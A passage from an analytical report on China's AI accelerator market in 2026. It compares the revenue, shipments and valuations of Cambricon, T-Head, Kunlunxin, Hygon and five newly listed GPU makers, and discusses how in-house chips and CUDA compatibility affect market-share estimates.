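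The 2026 profit forecast of 7.14 billion yuan that 中财网 carried on 19 November is harder to defend, because Cambricon would have to earn 3.4 billion in the fourth quarter after earning 1.4 billion in the third. The broker had probably not updated its numbers, although the third-quarter results had been public for almost a month. The range of 5.1 to 5.6 billion yuan that AIX财经 attributed to several large brokers in August is more realistic. Cambricon will reach the bottom of that range if it repeats its third-quarter profit.

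Morgan Stanley lowered its target for Cambricon's share price in August after checks with suppliers suggested that deliveries were below expectations, possibly because of slow growth in production capacity and a lack of memory, according to 顾 (2026), in *寒武纪上半年净利润同比翻倍 营收增速逐季放缓*. Cambricon's accounts are consistent with a supply shortage. A company short of customers would have a large stock of unsold chips, and Cambricon had almost no finished chips in June. Its advance payments to suppliers also suggest that it was competing for capacity. 金融科技日报's *存货82亿、现金流降66%，寒武纪在赌产能* (2026) is more sceptical and describes the purchases as a bet on capacity that has tied up much of the company's cash.

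Critics also object to Cambricon's share price. The company's market value passed one trillion yuan on 30 June 2026, and by 23 October the shares had fallen 37% from their late-June high. 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) puts the company's value that day at 586 billion yuan, which was still 118 times its annualized profit for the first nine months.

Cambricon's goal is 100 billion yuan of revenue for 2026 through 2028 combined. AIX财经 treated that as the figure for 2028 alone when it argued in August that the share price largely reflected it. The goals for 2026 and 2027 add up to 40.5 billion yuan, which leaves 59.5 billion for 2028. If Cambricon reached that and kept its present net margin of 39%, it would earn about 23 billion yuan in 2028, and October's market value would be 25 times that profit. Its 2028 revenue would have to be more than four times its 2026 goal, and it would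 have to keep a margin that its largest customers have an incentive to push down.

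## Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin

T-Head and Kunlunxin ship accelerators on a similar scale to Cambricon, but they are harder to value. Cambricon's accounts show what its customers pay, while T-Head and Kunlunxin are unlisted and each sells mainly to its owner. T-Head had 7% of units in IDC's first-half count and 5% of the market by value in Bernstein's forecast. Kunlunxin had 4% of units and 3% by value.

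### Why a cloud company designs its own accelerators

Baidu's founder, Robin Li, has explained the decision by cost. He said an accelerator from another company cost $10,000, while Baidu could make its own for 20,000 yuan (about $3,000), according to 伯虎财经's *AI时代，百度终于押对了？* (2026). Much of the difference is the supplier's profit. A cloud company that needs accelerators every year keeps paying that profit, as 超聚焦 points out in *昆仑芯IPO，该轮到百度挑队友了* (2026).

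A company that makes its own chips has to pay for the design, however few it uses. Cambricon had spent about 5.9 billion yuan on its data-centre chips and their software by June 2026. If another company spent the same and saved about 47,000 yuan per chip, based on Li's prices, it would break even after roughly 127,000 chips. Kunlunxin shipped nearly that many in 2025, and T-Head shipped more than twice as many. The real saving is probably smaller, since a 20,000-yuan chip may not do all the work of a $10,000 one.

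The second reason is supply. A company that designs its own chips doesn't depend on the US or Chinese government to let finished chips across the border, as a buyer of Nvidia's H20 does, but it still needs a foundry and memory.

A cloud company also knows what its chips will run. Alibaba can design for its own Qwen models and the services built on them, while Cambricon has to support whatever code its customers bring. Alibaba Cloud says that combining its chips, models and data centres makes its AI services cheaper for outside customers, but it gives no prices to compare.

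An in-house chip unit starts with a customer that has strong reasons to tolerate its early products. *昆仑芯为何需要一场「带货式」IPO？* (降噪NoNoise, 2026) says Baidu's orders let Kunlunxin skip some of the testing that outside buyers would have demanded and reach large volumes sooner, but also left people doubting whether Kunlunxin could manage without Baidu. Cambricon had no such backing after it lost Huawei as a customer, and did not make a full-year profit until 2025.

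An in-house chip unit can find it harder to sell to other companies. ByteDance and Tencent, two of the largest buyers of accelerators in China, compete with Alibaba and Baidu in cloud services and AI models. If they buy from T-Head or Kunlunxin, they pay a rival and depend on it for deliveries. ByteDance is also developing its own chip, according to 降噪NoNoise.

### T-Head's chips

T-Head sells its accelerators under the name Zhenwu. Alibaba launched the M890 in May 2026 and offers it in a supernode, a group of accelerators linked closely enough to work much like one large machine. The supernode was selling at scale by August, according to TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026). In July, T-Head open-sourced the software for its Zhenwu chips, as Wang reported in *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode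 service* (2026). This could help outside developers adapt their code without waiting for T-Head's engineers.

T-Head announced its next chip, the V900, on 22 September 2026. Its specification sheet lists 216 gigabytes of memory and a link between chips that carries 1,200 gigabytes a second, according to *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (2026). A single V900 could therefore hold the 70-billion-parameter model that takes at least five of Cambricon's Siyuan 290s. The chip also supports FP4, a format that stores each number in half a byte. Alibaba plans models of up to 10 trillion parameters. In FP4, the parameters alone would fill 5,000 gigabytes, which would take at least 24 V900s. The chips would have to exchange data constantly, so the speed of the link matters.

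Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called the V900 the most powerful AI chip in China and said it had three times the performance of the M890. The claim is hard to judge without knowing how T-Head measured the two chips, because an accelerator does more calculations per second with lower-precision numbers. Wu also said one cluster could hold up to 500,000 V900s. T-Head shipped 133,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026 and would need nearly two years at that rate to fill such a cluster. According to *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (Zhang, 2026), mass production and sales of the V900 should begin in the first quarter of 2027, so the chip can't affect market shares for 2026.

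Alibaba describes these chips as GPUs, but IDC counts them as non-GPU accelerators. If IDC used Alibaba's label, GPUs would outnumber non-GPU accelerators in the first-half count by 1.12 million to 0.88 million.

### T-Head's shipments and outside customers

Alibaba told investors that T-Head had shipped 470,000 AI chips in total by February 2026, according to moomoo's *Alibaba Group Q3 FY2026 earnings conference call*. IDC counted 265,000 for 2025, and at the first-half rate T-Head would have shipped about 44,000 more in January and February 2026. That leaves roughly 160,000 from before 2025. Estimates of the Chinese market in 2024 gave almost all of it to Nvidia and Huawei, so they may well have missed chips that Alibaba made for itself. But some of the 160,000 could be small, early products, or IDC's figure for 2025 could be too low.

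Demand at Alibaba has grown faster than T-Head's shipments. Alibaba's cloud revenue from outside customers rose 35% year on year in the last quarter of 2025, 40% in the next quarter, according to its results, and 45% in the quarter to June 2026 (Alibaba, 2026). T-Head shipped accelerators at the same rate in the first half of 2026 as in 2025. The M890 may have added more computing power than the unit count suggests, but it arrived only in May. Alibaba has also ordered from Huawei, so its own chips evidently do not meet all its needs.

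The Zhenwu line had served more than 650 customers by early August, according to TechNode. T-Head reaches outside customers mainly through Alibaba Cloud, according to 降噪NoNoise, so most of them probably rented computing power instead of buying chips. The customer count is a poor measure of chip volume, because a bank renting eight chips counts the same as a model developer renting 8,000.

Renting also makes it hard to say what share of T-Head's output goes to outsiders. A rented chip stays in Alibaba's data centre and on Alibaba's books while another company's model runs on it, so whether it counts as external or in-house depends on whether chips are classified by user or by buyer. It is unclear how many chips T-Head sells outright to other companies.

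Alibaba may be preparing T-Head to sell its chips more widely. *Alibaba chip unit T-Head triples capital amid AI hardware bet* (Cao, 2026) reported in June that T-Head's capital had tripled in its first injection in more than three years, and that Alibaba was reportedly working towards a spin-off and share listing.

### Kunlunxin's chips and clusters

Baidu set up a team to work on AI computing hardware in 2011, showed its first Kunlun chip in 2018 and began using it widely in its own services in 2020. In 2021 it turned the chip department into a separate company, Kunlunxin, which raised money at a valuation of 13 billion yuan.

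Kunlunxin's main product is now the P800. The company has delivered several clusters of around 10,000 P800 cards since 2025, and Baidu trained an important version of its ERNIE 5.1 model on an all-Chinese cluster, according to 钛媒体's *百度港股涨超8%，昆仑芯估值瞄准500亿美元*. This is better evidence of use in training than the vague mention of large-scale training in Cambricon's half-year report because it names a model, but it doesn't show how many cards Baidu used or how long the training took.

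Kunlunxin's next chip, the M100, is late. Baidu unveiled the inference chip in November 2025 and planned to launch it in early 2026, as LexisNexis' *China’s Baidu unveils new AI processors, supercomputing products* reported. Kunlunxin first showed it in public in July 2026, and Baidu now expects it to be ready for mass production by the end of the year, according to 第一财经's *百度昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026). Kunlunxin therefore had to make its gains in the first half of 2026 with older chips. Its published plans run to 2030 and include another chip, the M300, and clusters of a million cards.

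### Kunlunxin's revenue and outside orders

In January 2026, Kunlunxin filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong. On 3 November, Baidu denied rumours of a delay and said the application was still confidential, as 刘 reported in *网传昆仑芯IPO推迟 百度否认市场传闻* (2026). Kunlunxin has no public prospectus, so the revenue figures in circulation are estimates or leaks.

Estimates of Kunlunxin's revenue vary widely. Investment banks cited by 降噪NoNoise estimate about 2 billion yuan in 2024, 3.5 billion in 2025 and 6.6 billion in 2026, with a loss of about 200 million yuan in 2024 and a chance of breaking even in 2025. In December 2025 the Chinese technology site DoNews published lower figures, over 1 billion yuan for 2024 and over 2 billion for 2025. Dividing the 2025 revenue figures by the 116,000 cards that IDC counted that year gives about 30,000 yuan per card for the banks' estimate and a little over 17,000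 for the DoNews figure. The DoNews result is below Li's figure for the manufacturing cost, which makes the banks' estimate more believable, although Li may have been describing a different chip.

The banks' 2026 forecast for Kunlunxin is 6.6 billion yuan, or about $1.0 billion, compared with Bernstein's $0.7 billion. If the banks are right and the rest of Bernstein's forecast holds, Kunlunxin's share by value would be 4%, the same as its unit share.

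One of the bank estimates puts Kunlunxin's 2025 revenue from outside customers at 1.4 billion yuan, about 40% of its total. DoNews reported orders worth a billion yuan from the telecoms operator China Mobile. If Kunlunxin delivered all of them in 2025, China Mobile would have supplied about 70% of the outside revenue. In November 2025 the head of Baidu's cloud business, Shen Dou, also named China Merchants Bank, the grid operator China Southern Power Grid, the carmaker Geely and the phone maker vivo as customers. Tencent has since become a customer and ByteDance is considering becoming one, people familiar with the matter told Chinese media. Baidu told analysts in August that deliveries ranged from dozens of cards to tens of thousands, Yicai reported, so a few large buyers could outweigh all the others.

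Outside customers may have received well under 40% of the cards. If they paid the same price as Baidu, they received about 46,000 of the 116,000 cards. If they paid about 55,000 yuan per card, which is what Cambricon earned per accelerator that year, their 1.4 billion yuan bought only 25,000 cards, or 22% of the total. Baidu would then have paid about 23,000 yuan for each of its own cards, close to Li's cost of making one. That match is only weak evidence that Baidu paid less than outside customers, since selling a weaker chip to everyone at 30,000 yuan would produce the same revenue.

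Baidu's own need for accelerators is growing too. Its revenue from renting out GPU computing rose 191% year on year in the third quarter of 2026, according to 东方财富网's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026). That figure doesn't separate Kunlunxin's cards from Nvidia's. But while accelerators are scarce, each card Kunlunxin sells to Tencent leaves Baidu with one fewer to rent out.

### A share offering tied to chip orders

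The Information reported that Kunlunxin wants a valuation of US$50 billion and has asked investors to buy chips worth three to seven times their planned investment in the shares, according to The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. An experienced chip investor told 降噪NoNoise that the condition was not binding and set no deadline or amount for the purchases.

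If investors did follow the condition, an offering of only $500 million would bring in orders of $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion, compared with Kunlunxin's estimated 2026 sales of about $1.0 billion. The orders would raise Kunlunxin's market share only as fast as it could get chips made. They would also be weaker evidence of the chips' quality than ordinary orders, because the buyers would be paying partly for access to the shares.

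The $50 billion target valuation is about 16 times the valuation investors paid in July 2025 and about 50 times the banks' estimate of 2026 revenue. It was higher than Baidu's own market value at the time, roughly $36 billion to $38 billion. Baidu held 57.67% of Kunlunxin in May 2026, when the unit also began preparing for a listing in Shanghai. At the target valuation, that stake would be worth nearly $29 billion, leaving less than $10 billion of Baidu's market value for its search engine, cloud business and everything else it owns, so stock market investors evidently valued Kunlunxin at less than $50 billion.

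### What 100,000 in-house chips are worth

If Alibaba installed 100,000 of its own accelerators in 2026, they would make up about 2.1% of the nearly 4.8 million units that IDC expects to be shipped in China that year. Their share by value would depend on what T-Head charges Alibaba Cloud. That payment cancels out in Alibaba's group accounts, so analysts have to assume a price.

Li's two prices give a plausible range. The table assumes that all other vendors sell $23.0 billion of accelerators, which is Bernstein's forecast excluding Alibaba. The middle row applies Cambricon's gross margin of 55% to Li's manufacturing cost.

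| Basis for the price | Price per chip | Value of 100,000 chips | Share by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of making the chip | $3,000 | $0.30 billion | 1.3% |
| Cost plus Cambricon's margin | $6,700 | $0.67 billion | 2.8% |
| Price of a bought chip | $10,000 | $1.00 billion | 4.2% |

The same 100,000 chips can thus have three times the share by value under one assumption as under another. Valuing them at cost also means that T-Head's share shrinks as its chips become cheaper to make, even though Alibaba saves more.

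This explains much of the difference between T-Head's positions in the two rankings. If shipments continue at the first-half rate, Bernstein's forecast implies a value of about $4,500 for each T-Head accelerator. T-Head would match the forecast for Cambricon at $7,900 each, and the forecast for Hygon with Sugon at $7,500. At $10,000, Li's price for a bought chip, T-Head's output would be worth nearly $2.7 billion, and T-Head would rank second among Chinese makers by value as well as by units. At Li's manufacturing cost, the output would be worth only $0.8 billion.

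Bernstein could also have left out part of Alibaba's own use, but its figure is not far below the $1.5 billion in annual chip revenue that Wu reported in March 2026. That revenue must include Alibaba's own purchases, since most of the chips go into its cloud. At $1.5 billion, T-Head would still be behind Cambricon, but it might pass Hygon if Sugon's servers were excluded.

The low value may also mean that T-Head's chips do less work than Cambricon's, in which case even an outside buyer would pay less for them. An independent test of both chips on the same models would help settle this, as would the price of a large outright sale. A prospectus from T-Head or Kunlunxin should also help, because a company that lists its shares normally has to disclose its sales to its parent. However, an owner about to list its chip unit has a reason to set a high internal price, since this raises the unit's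 revenue without costing the group anything.

### Whether in-house chips belong in a market share

The argument for including T-Head and Kunlunxin is that their chips replace imports. Excluding them would raise Nvidia's share of IDC's first-half count from 34% to 38%, even though the number of Nvidia chips in China would be the same.

The argument against counting cards that Baidu uses itself is that market share usually measures success with buyers who have a choice. On that view, Kunlunxin's 2025 total should include only the 25,000 to 46,000 cards that outsiders probably bought. Kunlunxin would then fall from a tie with Cambricon at 116,000 cards to a place behind Hygon and MetaX, and probably behind Iluvatar CoreX.

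Both arguments overstate the difference between in-house and outside sales. Alibaba also orders from Huawei and reportedly from Cambricon, so T-Head has to compete for at least some of the space in Alibaba's data centres. Customers who rent Zhenwu chips could switch to another cloud company. Outside sales are also an unreliable measure of quality at the moment, because Huawei cannot meet demand and buyers accept whatever chips are available.

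In-house chips should therefore count towards the Chinese share of the market when measuring how far Chinese chips have replaced foreign ones, but they need a separate line when comparing T-Head with Cambricon or Hygon as suppliers. TrendForce already lists them separately, and its forecast of 23% for 2026 is about twice the 11% that T-Head and Kunlunxin have in IDC's first-half count. TrendForce may define the market more narrowly, which would give the two a larger share, or it may include chips from other internet companies that IDC lists among its unnamed suppliers.

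## Hygon and the smaller GPU makers

Hygon took in 14.95 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, more than 1.5 times as much as Cambricon, but IDC counted 50,000 to 70,000 Hygon accelerators in the first half, against at least 90,000 from Cambricon. Hygon also sells central processors, and its quarterly accounts do not separate them from accelerators. Five younger companies, Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame, went public between December 2025 and September 2026, so their accounts can now be used to check the part of IDC's count that is not broken down by company.

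### Processors under licence from AMD

Hygon started with central processors (CPUs), which every server needs to run its operating system and ordinary programs. In 2016 AMD agreed to license processor designs to joint ventures with Hygon for $293 million plus royalties. The designs use x86, the same instruction set as Intel's and AMD's processors. Most server software is written for x86, so a bank can switch from Intel to Hygon without rewriting its programs.

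In June 2019 the US government put Hygon and the server maker Sugon on the Entity List, and AMD stopped giving Hygon newer designs. Hygon kept the designs it had already licensed and has developed its later processors from them.

### How the accelerators run other companies' software

Hygon's accelerators are a separate line called deep computing units (DCUs), which are GPUs without the graphics functions. Hygon's 2022 listing prospectus describes an early model, the 8100, with 32 gigabytes of HBM2 memory, the same amount as Cambricon's Siyuan 290. The 8100 can also calculate with 64-bit numbers, a precision that weather models and physics simulations need but AI mostly does not. This makes it suitable for the supercomputing centres that Sugon has long supplied.

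The DCU's main attraction is its software. AMD publishes an open-source platform for its own GPUs, ROCm, which includes a programming interface called HIP. HIP's functions copy CUDA's almost one for one. The CUDA command that reserves memory on the chip is cudaMalloc, for example, and the HIP command is hipMalloc. Hygon built its DCU toolkit on ROCm, so a developer can bring over a CUDA program in four steps:

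1. A conversion tool replaces the CUDA names in the source code with HIP names.
2. Hygon's compiler turns the converted code into instructions for the DCU.
3. Where the program called one of Nvidia's mathematical libraries, it now calls Hygon's equivalent.
4. Engineers check the results and rewrite the parts that run slowly.

Code written for AMD's chips can skip the first step. Cambricon's customers, by contrast, have to rewrite or replace hand-tuned CUDA routines.

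### State shareholders and state buyers

Sugon is Hygon's largest shareholder, with 27.96% at the end of September 2026, according to Hygon's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026). Sugon's controlling shareholder is Beijing Zhongke Suanyuan, the state investor that also owns 16% of Cambricon. Investment companies owned by the city of Chengdu and its high-tech zone directly hold another 17% of Hygon.

The filing names no customers. Telecoms operators and state-owned banks have bought servers with Hygon processors through tenders that reserve part of the order for domestic designs, but those tenders are mainly evidence of demand for CPUs and give little indication of who buys DCUs. Hygon attributes its growth partly to a complete shift in the market from policy-driven to demand-driven localisation.

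Hygon's balance sheet gives that claim mixed support. Customer prepayments fell from 2.02 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 12 million at the end of September 2026, while the amount customers owed for delivered goods rose from 4.03 billion to 6.03 billion. Hygon presumably delivered one or more large prepaid orders during the year and has not attracted new ones on the same terms. Buyers worried about supply would be more willing to pay in advance, but a state customer with good credit may not need to.

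### Revenue to the third quarter of 2026

Hygon's revenue rose 58% in the first nine months of 2026, and its net profit rose 45% to 2.85 billion yuan. Third-quarter revenue rose 45% to 5.86 billion yuan, after growth of 67% in the first half. *Hygon's revenue jumps 58% on AI chip demand* (Li, 2026) reports this slowdown alongside a 51% slump in the company's share price.

The weaker profit growth is partly due to shares Hygon gave employees, which count as an expense. Without that expense, profit would have risen 77%. The drop in operating cash flow is more serious. Operations used 2.44 billion yuan, after bringing in 2.26 billion a year earlier, because Hygon nearly doubled its payments for goods and services to 12.5 billion yuan, as 张 reports in *海光信息Q3营收同比增长45.46%*. Like Cambricon, it has been stocking up on materials.

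### The merger with Sugon

Sugon has long bought Hygon's chips. On 25 May 2025 the two companies announced that Hygon would absorb Sugon. Under the terms they published in June, each Sugon share would be exchanged for 0.5525 Hygon shares. The combined company would have sold everything from the processor to the finished computing centre, as Huawei does.

They called off the merger on 9 December 2025. In their announcements, they said that the deal's size and the number of parties had prolonged the preparations, that the market had changed considerably since the process began, and that conditions were not right. The two remain separate listed companies.

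Bernstein's forecast gives Hygon and Sugon a single entry of $2.0 billion, very probably because Bernstein expected the two companies to have merged by 2026. TMTPost reported the forecast on 5 December 2025, four days before the merger collapsed.

Adding the two companies' sales together also risks double counting. Suppose Hygon sells Sugon eight accelerators at 60,000 yuan each, and Sugon resells them in a server priced 38% above the accelerators alone, the premium Epoch AI cites for an Nvidia server. Hygon records 480,000 yuan in revenue and Sugon about 662,000, for a total of 1.14 million yuan from 480,000 yuan's worth of accelerators. If the companies had merged, the first sale would have been internal and excluded from the accounts, leaving only the 662,000 yuan from the server.

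### What Hygon's accelerators could be worth

At 6.67 yuan to the dollar, Hygon's nine-month revenue was $2.24 billion, already more than Bernstein's full-year figure for both companies. Bernstein must therefore have counted only part of Hygon's sales, based on an assumption about how much of the business is accelerators. The published accounts of the forecast don't include that assumption.

If Hygon's fourth-quarter revenue equals its third-quarter revenue, it will take in 20.8 billion yuan ($3.12 billion) in 2026. The table shows how much its accelerators would be worth if they made up different proportions of that total. It assumes 120,000 accelerators for the year, twice the midpoint of IDC's first-half range, and leaves Bernstein's $22.2 billion for all other vendors unchanged.

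| Accelerators as a proportion of Hygon's revenue | Accelerator sales | Revenue per accelerator | Share of the market by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.31 billion | $2,600 | 1% |
| 25% | $0.78 billion | $6,500 | 3% |
| 40% | $1.25 billion | $10,400 | 5% |
| 64% | $2.00 billion | $16,600 | 8% |

The first row matches the split in the 2022 prospectus, where DCUs made up about a tenth of 2021 revenue. That share is surely out of date, since the large demand for AI chips came later. The last row shows what Hygon would need to reach $2.0 billion without help from Sugon. It would have to earn more per accelerator than Huawei charged for a 950PR in the autumn of 2026, and CPUs, its original business, would bring in barely a third of its revenue.

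The third row is close to what Cambricon earns per accelerator and looks like a reasonable upper limit. At about $3,000 each, roughly what Iluvatar CoreX earned per card in 2025, Hygon's accelerators would be worth under $0.4 billion. Hygon alone therefore likely has 2% to 5% of the market by value, compared with 3% by units. Its second place among the smaller Chinese makers in Bernstein's forecast depends on Sugon, or on an assumption about the split that nobody outside Bernstein can check.

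IDC's unit figure for Hygon avoids this problem because it counts cards. Unlike IDC's figure for Cambricon, however, it has no outside confirmation, because Hygon's revenue is consistent with almost any number of DCUs.

### Five newly listed companies

The table compares the latest accounts of Hygon and the five younger companies, with monetary figures in millions of yuan. Enflame's chips use the company's own architecture, so they are not strictly GPUs, but Enflame competes for the same orders.

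| Company | Period in 2026 | Revenue | Change on a year earlier | Net profit | Gross margin | Listing | IDC's latest unit figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon | January to September | 14,955 | +58% | 2,847 | 57% | Shanghai, August 2022 | 50,000 to 70,000 (first half of 2026) |
| Moore Threads | January to September | 3,289 | +319% | 38 | 54% | Shanghai, December 2025 | 50,000 to 70,000 (first half of 2026) |
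| MetaX | January to September | 2,824 | +128% | 639 | not available | Shanghai, December 2025 | about 66,000 (2025) |
| Enflame | January to September | 2,332 | +332% | −754 | 32% | Shanghai, September 2026 | none |
| Biren | January to June | 1,236 | +1,998% | −377 | 43% | Hong Kong, January 2026 | none |
| Iluvatar CoreX | January to June | 946 | +192% | 106 | 17% | Hong Kong, January 2026 | about 50,000 (2025) |

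**Moore Threads** sells the MTT S5000, a GPU for training and inference, to cloud companies, model developers, telecoms operators and research institutes, according to 每日经济新闻's *摩尔线程：第三季度净利润为4926.04万元 同比环比均扭亏为盈* (2026). It also makes graphics cards for consumers. Its third-quarter revenue was 1.55 billion yuan, up 55% from the second quarter and 1,774% from a year earlier. The quarterly rise is a better measure of its growth, because revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only about 83 million yuan, far less than in the quarters before it.

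The small profit depends on income from outside the main business. Excluding one-off items, Moore Threads lost 131 million yuan in the nine months, although it made 20 million in the third quarter, according to 上海证券报's *单季扣非净利润转正 境内外机构加仓国产GPU龙头* (2026). Operations used 3.31 billion yuan of cash, and inventory reached 3.36 billion, more than the company's sales for the nine months. Those chips could go into a 100,000-card cluster that Moore Threads and JD Cloud plan to build, which would need more cards than the company shipped in the first half.

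**MetaX** made a net profit of 639 million yuan in the first three quarters, but 380 million of that came from one-off items, the largest being gains on financial assets, according to 凤凰网财经's *沐曦股份前三季度扭亏赚6.39亿元，近六成来自金融资产收益* (2026). Those assets gained 926 million yuan in the first half and lost 383 million in the third quarter. The chip business improved. Excluding one-off items, MetaX lost 49 million yuan in the first half and made 308 million in the third quarter. Third-quarter revenue was 1.5 billion yuan, more than in the first two quarters combined. MetaX, whose customers include computing centres, attributes the growth to a marked rise in GPU shipments, but 万's *GPU出货量显著提升，沐曦股份Q3营收同比大增367.12%* doesn't give the number of units.

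**Biren** has the highest growth rate in the group. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, reports first-half revenue of $183.9 million, up nearly 2,000%, and treats it as a sign that Chinese buyers have decisively left Nvidia. The figures match Biren's results announcement of 28 August, which gives revenue of 1.236 billion yuan, up 1,997.6%, as 凤凰网科技 reported in *壁仞科技发布2026年上半年财报* (2026). That is $185 million at October's exchange rate.

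Biren's revenue in the first half of 2025 was 58.9 million yuan (less than $9 million), equivalent to sales of fewer than 2,000 cards at 30,000 yuan each. *国产GPU厂商壁仞科技预告2026上半年营收暴涨超18倍* (IT之家, 2026) summarises a notice to the Hong Kong exchange in which Biren warned investors that this low base, together with the delivery of high-end products mostly in the second half of 2025, magnified its growth. If Biren had started from Iluvatar CoreX's revenue of 324 million yuan in the first half of 2025, the same sales would have meant growth of 281%. Cambricon's revenue grew only 108% over the same period, but the increase was 3.1 billion yuan, compared with 1.2 billion for Biren.

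Biren's loss fell from 1.6 billion yuan to 377 million, but this overstates the improvement in its business. More than a billion yuan of the earlier loss was tied to accounting for investors' rights to sell back their shares, which ended with the listing. Its adjusted loss fell by 39%, from 552 million yuan to 337 million. Biren says its customers have become more varied, but its notice doesn't mention the large cloud companies to which Hart attributes the increase.

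**Iluvatar CoreX** sells one series of GPUs for training and another for inference, and ByteDance is among its reported customers. It had delivered more than 52,000 GPUs by June 2025, according to its listing document. Its growth in 2026 came mostly from the cheaper inference series. Revenue from that series rose 652%, while the company's gross margin fell from 50.1% to 17.2%, according to 时代财经's *天数智芯靠炒股浮盈扭亏，主业仍不赚钱* (2026). As a result, total revenue nearly tripled from a year earlier, but gross profit stayed at about 163 million yuan.

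Iluvatar CoreX reported a net profit of 106 million yuan only because of a gain on one investment. In April 2026 it put 100 million yuan into the share offering of SJ Semiconductor, a chip-packaging firm, and by the end of June the stake had gained 756 million yuan on paper. Without that gain, Iluvatar CoreX would have lost about 650 million yuan before any tax effect, slightly more than the 609 million yuan it lost a year earlier.

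**Enflame** depends heavily on Tencent, which was its largest shareholder before its September listing. Its prospectus shows that Tencent and companies buying on Tencent's behalf accounted for roughly 70% of sales in the first nine months of 2025. This makes Enflame commercially similar to T-Head and Kunlunxin, although Tencent does not control it. Enflame raised about 6.1 billion yuan in the listing, according to 中国经济网's *燧原科技前三季度亏损7.54亿 9月上市募61亿中信证券保荐* (2026).

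Enflame's third-quarter revenue was 1.21 billion yuan, more than it made in the first half. That fits the Tencent executive's statement in June that Tencent would bring in more domestic chips later in the year. Enflame lost 122 million yuan in the quarter, and management expects a profit in 2027 unless something outside its control seriously disrupts the business, according to 金融界's *燧原科技：若经营不受不可抗力重大影响，预计2027年合并报表盈利* (2026). Customers' advance payments rose to more than 18 times their level at the end of 2025, while Hygon's fell. These payments are firmer evidence of coming deliveries than Enflame's statement that it has plenty of orders.

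### Compatibility with CUDA as a selling point

Hygon, Moore Threads and MetaX all tell customers that programs written for Nvidia's GPUs can be moved to theirs with little work. Moore Threads' platform, MUSA, follows CUDA's programming model and comes with a conversion tool, and MetaX offers something similar. This helps most when a customer has a lot of unusual code and few engineers, as a university or a bank might. These customers can't expect a chipmaker to adapt each of their programs, and rewriting them might cost more than the cards.

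Analysts cited in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) say developers are turning to compatibility layers for domestic chips. These layers also lower the risk of buying from a small company, because the customer's code still runs on Nvidia hardware if the supplier fails.

Converted code often runs slowly, however, because good CUDA code is designed around Nvidia's hardware, and conversion tools can rename functions but can't redesign the calculation. Nvidia's GPUs execute threads, the parallel strands of a program, in groups of 32, while AMD's data-centre GPUs and Hygon's DCUs use groups of 64. A routine arranged for groups of 32 may leave half of each group idle on a DCU, which limits it to half the chip's speed until someone reorganises it. The fastest routines for language models are even harder to convert because they often use instructions specific to one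 generation of Nvidia's matrix hardware, with no direct counterpart on other chips.

How much speed customers lose is uncertain. Hart writes that MUSA remains years behind CUDA in developer tools and framework support, but reports no test. Moore Threads, however, says its inference system offers better value than advanced foreign systems by using one type of chip to process the user's prompt and another to generate the answer, as 杨 (2026) reports in *摩尔线程2026年第三季度营收达15.5亿元，同比增长1773.9%*. This claim also comes without published measurements, and value depends on the price of the cards as much as on their speed.

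Compatibility also makes a chipmaker dependent on Nvidia's decisions. When Nvidia adds a number format or a new way of moving data, its Chinese followers have to reproduce the feature, in hardware if necessary, after Nvidia's customers have begun using it. They may also be unable to adopt a design that suits Chinese memory or manufacturing better if it departs too far from the CUDA model. Nvidia's licence adds a legal limit by forbidding users to translate the compiled output of its tools for other companies' chips. Recompiling a customer's own source code avoids that clause, and Moore Threads said in 2024 that the clause did not affect MUSA or its conversion tool.

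Nvidia still somewhat influences chipmakers that reject compatibility with it, because their customers mostly use PyTorch and similar frameworks, whose developers tend to support Nvidia's hardware first. But working at the framework level lets Huawei and Cambricon design their chips as they like.

The market so far suggests that compatibility helps but isn't decisive. Huawei, T-Head and Cambricon ship the most accelerators of any Chinese companies, and all three sell non-GPU designs. Huawei alone shipped about twice as many accelerators in the first half of 2026 as all Chinese GPU makers combined. Among the smaller companies, Enflame, which uses its own architecture, increased revenue by 332%, close to Moore Threads' 319%. The comparison is imperfect because Enflame had Tencent's help, but compatibility matters less to a customer of Tencent's size, which can pay for the adaptation once and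 spread the cost over tens of thousands of chips.

The advantage of CUDA compatibility may also be shrinking for popular models. According to 金证研, most Chinese chipmakers took more than ten days to adapt DeepSeek-R1 after its release in January 2025. Several of them supported Step 5 Preview, a Chinese model released on 15 October 2026, on the first day. If every supplier can run well-known models as soon as they are released, CUDA compatibility matters mainly for other work, such as scientific programs, older models and customers' own experiments. That work is probably a smaller market than the internet companies' data centres.

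### How much of the unnamed 19% they explain

Chinese makers probably shipped about 340,000 of the 380,000 accelerators behind the unnamed 19%, and AMD and other foreign suppliers the rest. The five younger companies' first-half revenues were as follows, with third-quarter revenue subtracted from the nine-month total where necessary:

> Moore Threads 1,737 + MetaX 1,324 + Biren 1,236 + Enflame 1,120 + Iluvatar CoreX 946 = 6,363 million yuan

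Dividing this by the average revenue per accelerator gives the number shipped. Cambricon's average of at least 60,000 yuan would be too high for most of the group. Iluvatar CoreX had revenue of 1.03 billion yuan in 2025, according to DoNews, and IDC counted about 50,000 of its cards, or about 21,000 yuan each. MetaX's average that year was about 24,000 yuan, if its fourth quarter resembled its third. Moore Threads earned 25,000 to 35,000 yuan per accelerator in the first half of 2026, although its revenue includes consumer cards and complete clusters.

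| Average revenue per accelerator | Accelerators shipped by the five | Share of IDC's total |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 yuan | 106,000 | 5% |
| 30,000 yuan | 212,000 | 11% |
| 25,000 yuan | 255,000 | 13% |
| 21,000 yuan | 303,000 | 15% |

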